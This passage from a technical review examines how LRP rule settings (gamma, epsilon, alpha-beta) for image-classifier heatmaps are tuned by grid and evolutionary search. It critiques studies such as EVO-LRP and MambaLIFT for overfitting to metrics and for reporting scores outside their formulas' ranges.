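On the transformer, the gamma averages settled more slowly than those for gradient times input. A likely reason, which the researchers did not check, is that some neurons break the condition on negative contributions. For example, a neuron with contributions of +0.01 and −1 has a denominator of 1.01 − 1 = 0.01 when gamma is 100, so its shares are +101 and −100. This cannot happen in an active ReLU neuron without a bias, but a transformer has layers without ReLUs, where neurons with negative sums can carry relevance. The researchers also found signs that a few images had very large distances at a gamma of 100, and they suggest that 100 is often too small.

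These experiments show that z-plus heatmaps vary less between altered copies, but not that they are more accurate. Noise with a variance of 1 is about as strong as a normalized image, so the network may base its decision on different features in different copies, and a faithful heatmap would then vary too. Averaging also removes only the variation between copies, so if a rule gives the same heatmap for a cat and a dog in every copy, the averages will be the same.

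## Searching for the best rule settings

Perturbation and localization tests give a heatmap a numerical score, so a computer can try many rule settings and keep the one that scores best. This could replace the judgement by eye behind the hand-made presets. Engineers usually tune a setting such as the learning rate by measuring the network's accuracy on labelled photographs, but nobody has the correct heatmaps for those photographs, so a search over rule settings can only improve an indirect measure of whether a heatmap is correct.

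To set up a search, a researcher chooses which numbers to vary, which score to optimize and which images to use. Six values of gamma for each of the 16 layers of VGG-16 give about 2.8 trillion possible settings, so researchers make neighbouring layers share a value or use an algorithm that concentrates on promising settings. Scoring the heatmaps can also take much longer than computing them. In Bermúdez Schettino's experiments, computing an LRP explanation took about four seconds, and scoring it with the perturbation test took about five minutes.

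*HiLRP* (2026), an LRP method for vision transformers, treats gamma as a trade-off between cleaner maps and a fair balance of positive and negative relevance. It uses a gamma of 0.25 almost everywhere but needs a lower value in the deep convolutional stacks of hybrid networks.

### A grid of gamma values on VGG-13

Pahde and colleagues ran a grid search, which tries every combination of a few chosen values. They used a VGG-13 with batch normalization and divided its layers into four groups: convolutional layers 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10, and the dense layers. Each group had its own gamma, which could be 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10. That gives 1,296 combinations, and they tried each one on the original network and on its canonized version, for a total of 2,592. (The caption to their example heatmaps groups the layers differently and counts up to a 13th convolutional layer, but VGG-13 has only ten.)

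Pahde and colleagues scored the heatmaps for faithfulness, localization, sparseness, stability and class-dependence. High values of gamma in the lowest layers improved most of these scores, which they attribute to less noise in the heatmaps. The highest gamma tested, 10, limits a neuron's amplification to 1.2. This is close to the limit of 1 for z-plus, so higher values would have changed little.

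Stability depended mainly on gamma in the lowest group of layers and not at all on gamma elsewhere, plausibly because the lowest layers come last in the backward pass, so a high gamma there can smooth out fluctuations from the layers above. Class-dependence varied mostly with gamma in the dense layers. This agrees with the picture of a cat and a dog, where uniform z-plus seemed to lose the class information in the dense layers, and it supports the usual practice of using different rules in the dense layers and the rest of the network.

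Faithfulness, localization and sparseness were each best with a different combination of rule settings, and these combinations produced different heatmaps. A user who runs this search therefore still has to decide which property matters most.

Most of these conclusions come from averages. To measure the effect of one group's gamma, Pahde and colleagues fixed it and averaged the score over all 216 combinations of the other three. Averages of this kind can hide the best combination. Suppose there are only two groups, each with a low or a high gamma, and the scores are:

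| | Upper group low | Upper group high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower group low | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Lower group high | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Average | 4 | 2.5 | |

On average, a high gamma scores best in the lower group and a low gamma scores best in the upper group. That combination scores only 3, while a low gamma in both groups scores 5. It is therefore better to copy the best complete combination from such a search than to combine the values with the best average in each group.

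The grid also contained only the gamma rule, so the search cannot show whether the epsilon rule would do better in the middle layers, or the box or flat rule at the pixels. Pahde and colleagues describe the search as a demonstration that these settings matter, and suggest random search or evolutionary algorithms for larger problems.

### Two composites and fifty axolotls

Bermúdez Schettino instead started from two existing composites for VGG-16 and asked whether their parameter values were well chosen. In the tutorial's composite, he varied the gamma of the lower convolutional layers and the epsilon of the upper ones. In the composite whose gamma shrinks towards the output, he varied gamma in two groups of middle layers. Each parameter could be zero or one of 15 values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1, which gave 16 × 16 = 256 settings per composite.

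He used all 50 axolotl photographs in the ImageNet validation set. For each setting, he divided the images into patches of 8 × 8 pixels, filled them in by inpainting, and measured the area under the curve of the class score. This area should be small when the most relevant patches are removed first and large when the least relevant are. As a check, he also removed patches in random order. The score then stayed constant across all settings, as expected, because a random order doesn't depend on the heatmap.

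| Composite | Order of removal | Best setting | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial (by hand: gamma 0.25, epsilon 0.25) | Most relevant first | Gamma 0.27, epsilon 1.0 | 243 |
| Tutorial | Least relevant first | Gamma 0.14, epsilon 1.0 | 629 |
| Shrinking gamma (by hand: 0.25, then 0.1) | Most relevant first | Gamma 0.14, then 0.04 | 251 |
| Shrinking gamma | Least relevant first | Gamma 0.07, then 0.07 | 605 |

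When the most relevant patches were removed first, the tutorial's composite scored well over a broad region, with gamma between about 0.1 and 1 and epsilon between about 0.4 and 1. The hand-picked gamma of 0.25 lies inside this region and almost matches the best value, but the hand-picked epsilon of 0.25 is somewhat too low. The best epsilon was 1.0, the largest value tested, so the true optimum could be higher.

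The effect of removing the least relevant patches first is less clear. The best heatmaps Bermúdez Schettino displays for this order have gammas of 0.14 and 0.07, although he writes that the best gamma is zero or close to it because a high gamma suppresses the negative contributions that this order depends on. On his logarithmic grid, 0.04, 0.07, 0.14 and 0.27 are neighbouring values, so the best settings for the two orders never differ by more than one step in either number, which is a much smaller difference than his explanation implies.

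The tutorial's composite beat the simpler scheme in both orders, but only by 3% to 4%, and he does not test whether the difference could be due to chance. He found the best heatmaps almost indistinguishable by eye. All 50 images show the same kind of animal, and he used the same images to choose the best settings and to score them. The search is therefore decent evidence that the hand-picked values are not badly wrong for VGG-16, but poor evidence for changing epsilon to 1.

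He concludes that there is no global optimum, because the best settings depend on the metric and on what the user wants from the heatmap. Pahde and colleagues' results support this better than his do, because they cover a wider range of metrics.

### An evolutionary search over every layer

Both of these searches varied at most four numbers at a time. *EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) tuned a separate value for every trainable layer of VGG-16. One set of searches used the alpha-beta rule in every layer, each with its own alpha, and set beta to alpha minus 1. Another set used the epsilon rule in every layer, each with its own epsilon between 0 and 1.

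A grid is hopeless with 16 numbers, so they used an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It works as follows:

1. Start with a guess for all 16 numbers and a spread around it, which here was 0.5.
2. Draw a population of random settings from a bell-shaped cloud around the guess. The population here was 100.
3. Make heatmaps with each setting and score them.
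4. Move the centre of the cloud towards the settings that scored best.
5. Reshape the cloud so that it stretches in directions where good settings lie and shrinks in others.
6. Repeat from step 2, here up to 300 times.

Step 5 gives the algorithm its name. If good settings tend to combine a high alpha in one layer with a low alpha in the next, the cloud tilts toward such pairs, and the next population contains more of them. The algorithm uses only the scores, not their gradients, so it suits heatmap metrics, which usually involve ranking or masking pixels and have no useful gradient with respect to the rule settings.

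Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues ran separate searches for three scores: faithfulness correlation, sparseness and average sensitivity. Faithfulness correlation measures whether masking pixels with more relevance changes the output more, and average sensitivity measures instability. They tuned the settings on a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs, then evaluated the result on the ImageNet validation set. Each search could try up to 30,000 settings, so a full run would produce up to 1.9 million heatmaps.

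The table compares the tuned rules with three untuned methods. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image.

| Score | Alpha-beta, tuned | Epsilon, tuned | LRP-0 | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 1.46 | 0.058 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 2.24 |
| Sparseness (higher is better) | 0.670 | 0.723 | 0.492 | 0.245 | 0.481 |
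| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.273 | 0.852 | 1.16 | 0.415 | 0.616 |

In these results, tuned alpha-beta scores much better than LRP-0 on all three metrics. Tuned epsilon is sparser and somewhat more stable than LRP-0, but less faithful.

The comparison leaves out the most useful baselines: an untuned alpha-beta rule, z-plus and a ready-made preset. Much of the advantage over LRP-0 may come from the choice of rule rather than the search. On VGG-16, for example, z-plus and alpha 2 with beta 1 were already far more stable than LRP-0 without any tuning. The sparseness result is not obviously impressive. Pahde and colleagues measured a sparseness of 0.84 for the preset based on alpha 2 and beta 1 on a canonized VGG-16, although the two studies used different images and may have computed the score differently.

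### Why the composite search did not win

Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues also let the search choose a different rule for each layer. They report that this did not consistently beat a single rule with tuned values. This seems at first to contradict arguments for composites, such as Sarpong and Commey's statement that composites are empirically more faithful than any single rule.

The result is much weaker than it sounds. A uniform setting is a composite that uses the same rule in every layer, so the best composite can never score worse than the best uniform rule. If a search over composites finds nothing better, either the two optima are equally good or the search missed the better one. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues suggest the second explanation when they say that composites were hard to tune because the search had many dimensions and required a lot of computation. They publish no scores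 for these attempts.

The single rule in this search is also more flexible than the uniform rules in earlier comparisons. With a separate alpha for every layer, the search could use z-plus in some layers and alpha 2 with beta 1 in others, which is part of what a composite does. But it could not reproduce LRP-0 in the dense layers, because a fixed alpha does not adjust to the balance between a neuron's positive and negative contributions.

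There may also be a problem in the first layer, where the inputs are pixels. Their printed formula separates weights by sign rather than contributions by sign, and they apply the same rule to every layer, including the first. If the pixel values are normalized, some are negative, and the positive-weight terms can nearly cancel. For example, two pixels of 1 and −0.9 with weights of 1 would get shares of 10 and −9 from these terms alone. A composite with the box or flat rule in the first layer avoids this.

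### Scores outside their possible range

Several of the published faithfulness scores are inconsistent with the printed formula. The formula takes the absolute value of a correlation, so each score, and any average of scores, should lie between 0 and 1. But tuned alpha-beta reaches 1.46 and LIME reaches 2.24.

The score of 1.46 is also surprisingly large. Pahde and colleagues measured faithfulness correlation for three methods on VGG-16 with Pascal VOC photographs and got values between 0.03 and 0.05. They explain that masking a small random set of pixels barely changes a network's output, which leaves little to correlate. The scores of 0.086 for LRP-0 and 0.058 for epsilon are of roughly the same order as theirs.

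The code may have computed something like a covariance, which, unlike a correlation, is not divided by the spread of the two quantities. Multiplying a heatmap by ten would then multiply its score by ten without changing what the heatmap shows. The search had no upper limit on alpha, and higher alphas tend to increase the total amount of positive and negative relevance, so the search could have raised the score partly by making the relevance values larger. This is only a guess, but until someone identifies the quantity, the 17-fold lead over LRP-0 is not evidence of any particular gain in faithfulness.

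The sparseness formula has a different fault. As printed, it divides the sum of the absolute relevances by the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if one pixel holds all the relevance, and 224 if the relevance is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image. The formula therefore gives lower values to more concentrated heatmaps and never goes below 1. But the paper describes a score between 0 and 1 for which higher is better, and all its published values are below 1. The code probably used the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. Pahde and colleagues attribute that index to the same source that Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues cite for sparseness. If the code did use it, the sparseness results may be sound despite the error in the printed formula.

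The stated range for average sensitivity is also 0 to 1, but LRP-0 scores 1.16. The printed formula is a distance between two heatmaps, which has no upper limit, so the stated range is probably wrong here.

The result for the epsilon rule raises a separate doubt. With a tiny epsilon in every layer, the epsilon rule is practically LRP-0, and the search allowed such values. A search that optimized faithfulness should therefore have reached at least about 0.086, the score of LRP-0, but it reached only 0.058. The search may have stopped too early, or the two scores may have come from different code, since the LRP-0 baseline used a standard library called Captum.

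A smaller sign of incomplete searching is that the experiments that optimized two scores at once reached a sparseness of 0.672, while the search for sparseness alone reached 0.670. The difference is negligible, but the search for sparseness alone should have reached a value at least as high.

The scores also hardly conflicted in those experiments. The best compromise between faithfulness and sparseness scored 1.44 and 0.672 respectively, about the same as the best result for each score alone. Pahde and colleagues had found that different metrics favour different settings. Both results could be right, since the searches used different rules and scores. But the meaning of the faithfulness score is unknown, so the newer result is weak evidence that the conflict has gone away.

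### Tuning a heatmap to its own score

Even when the numbers are correct, a better score does not guarantee a more accurate heatmap. A search can give misleading results in two ways, which need different checks.

The first is luck, because the best of many settings usually scores well partly because of the images it was tested on. This risk seems small for EVO-LRP. The faithfulness scores of individual images had a standard deviation of 0.11, so an average over 64 images has a standard error of about 0.014. Even if all 30,000 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, luck would raise the top score by only about 0.06.

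The larger risk is that the search exploits a flaw in the perturbation test. Suppose an animal's fur contributes 5 to the class score and its eye contributes 4. Blurring the eye removes all 4, but blurring the fur removes only 2 of its 5, because the colour survives. A correct heatmap ranks the fur first, but the test rates a heatmap that ranks the eye first more highly, because the class score then drops by 4 at the first step instead of 2. This flaw may not affect the result when a researcher compares two or three presets, but an algorithm that tries thousands of settings will tend to find the ones that overrate eyes. More images would not help, because blurring has the same effect on all of them. A search with 16 free numbers is also more likely to exploit such flaws than a search with two.

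The sparseness search in EVO-LRP may be an example. It produced heatmaps with sharp red and blue outlines around objects. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues find this intriguing because early stages of human vision also detect edges, and they suggest that the network may recognize objects by their contours. But the search rewarded heatmaps that concentrate relevance on few pixels, and outlines do that. The same network produced broader heatmaps when the search optimized faithfulness or stability. The outlines may therefore reflect the score chosen for the search more than what the network learned.

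Some of the paper's most striking pictures also depend heavily on a step unrelated to tuning. In a photograph of a loaf and a bottle, the heatmap for "wine bottle" marks the bottle in red and the bread in blue. The researchers made it by subtracting a heatmap for all classes from a heatmap for that class alone. This removes what the classes have in common and would increase the contrast under most rules.

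The faithfulness score as printed takes an absolute value, so a search that uses it also cannot select rule settings for how well they distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

### Fresh images and a changed test

Searches from 2026 separate tuning from testing more carefully. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) used VMamba, an image network that scans patches in sequence instead of using attention. Before testing, they fixed a list of gamma values for MambaLRP and for their own method, which compares each image with a reference image. They chose the best values on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on 1,000 others. The score was the area between the perturbation curves, with the perturbed parts of each image replaced by the average colour.

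| Gamma for MambaLRP | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the tuning images | 1.89 | 3.79 | 3.85 | 3.84 | 3.82 |

Using some gamma instead of none doubles the score, but the exact value hardly matters between 0.15 and 0.35. The best value, 0.25, is the one common presets already use. It scored 3.88 on the fresh images, so the search had not merely fitted the tuning set. It also scored 3.72 on a larger version of the network without retuning.

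Testing on new images doesn't fix the flaws in the score, so Kakati and Puhan also changed how they replaced pixels in the test. When they used the average colour, their method beat MambaLRP by 0.28 on the smaller network and by 0.09 on the larger one. When they blurred the pixels instead, the lead on the smaller network shrank to between 0.00 and 0.12, and the two methods were equivalent on the larger network by the standard they had set in advance. The heatmaps were the same in both tests, so most of the advantage on the smaller network depended on the kind of replacement used in tuning.

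*Playing the Network Backward* went further and tested its tuned settings on scores of a different kind. It tried 2,021 configurations of many explanation methods on a small validation set and selected two settings for each method, one for localization and one for faithfulness. It then evaluated both once on the test images. The methods included AttnLRP, a 2024 version of LRP for transformers whose gamma had already been chosen by grid search.

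The paper's adaptation of the alpha-beta rule, tuned for localization on a vision transformer, passed the test on new images. It also kept its lead on Pascal VOC photographs without retuning, although every rival method was retuned for them. It placed 46% of the relevance on the object, compared with 41% for the best rival. These results alone do not show that the search found a better explanation.

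The faithfulness scores do not support that conclusion. The researchers replaced the top 20% of pixels and averaged the class score over the course of the replacement, so a lower result is better. The paper's method scored 7.48 when tuned for localization and 6.78 when tuned for faithfulness, both worse than AttnLRP's 6.43. On Pascal VOC, the established LRP rules were again more faithful.

Another independent check is to replace the trained weights with random ones, which should completely change any heatmap that depends on what the network learned. In the same study, epsilon heatmaps on VGG-16 kept a rank correlation of 0.34 with the originals after every layer had random weights. Heatmaps from the settings tuned for localization depended slightly more on the weights than those from the untuned version. None of the searches on VGG-13 and VGG-16 used this test to choose between settings.

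### Tuning with a known answer

The most direct remedy is to tune on artificial tasks where the relevant pixels are known. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) does this for LIME and for a method it introduces, neither of which is related to LRP. It runs 200 trials of Bayesian optimization on a validation set, choosing each new setting based on the scores of earlier ones. The score is the earth mover's distance between the heatmap and the correct mask, which measures how much relevance would have to move, and how far, to turn the heatmap into the mask. Relevance just outside the object is therefore penalized less than relevance on the far side of the image.

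The same procedure would work for LRP, but the best settings might suit only the task used to find them. A search on CLEVR-XAI would probably choose z-plus for the hidden layers, since that rule did best there, but z-plus in every layer came last on the images of circles and squares. A known answer makes the score reliable, but the task may not resemble the real one. It may be more useful to tune on photographs and keep artificial tasks for the final test, especially tasks that require the heatmap to distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

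Pahde and colleagues suggest that the search could also aim for LRP settings that imitate a slower method such as SHAP. SHAP estimates a feature's average effect on the output when it is added to different combinations of other features. A close imitation would give similar explanations with much less computation. It would also depend on SHAP's assumptions about what stands in for a missing feature in the network's input. Choosing a replacement in a perturbation test raises the same difficulty.
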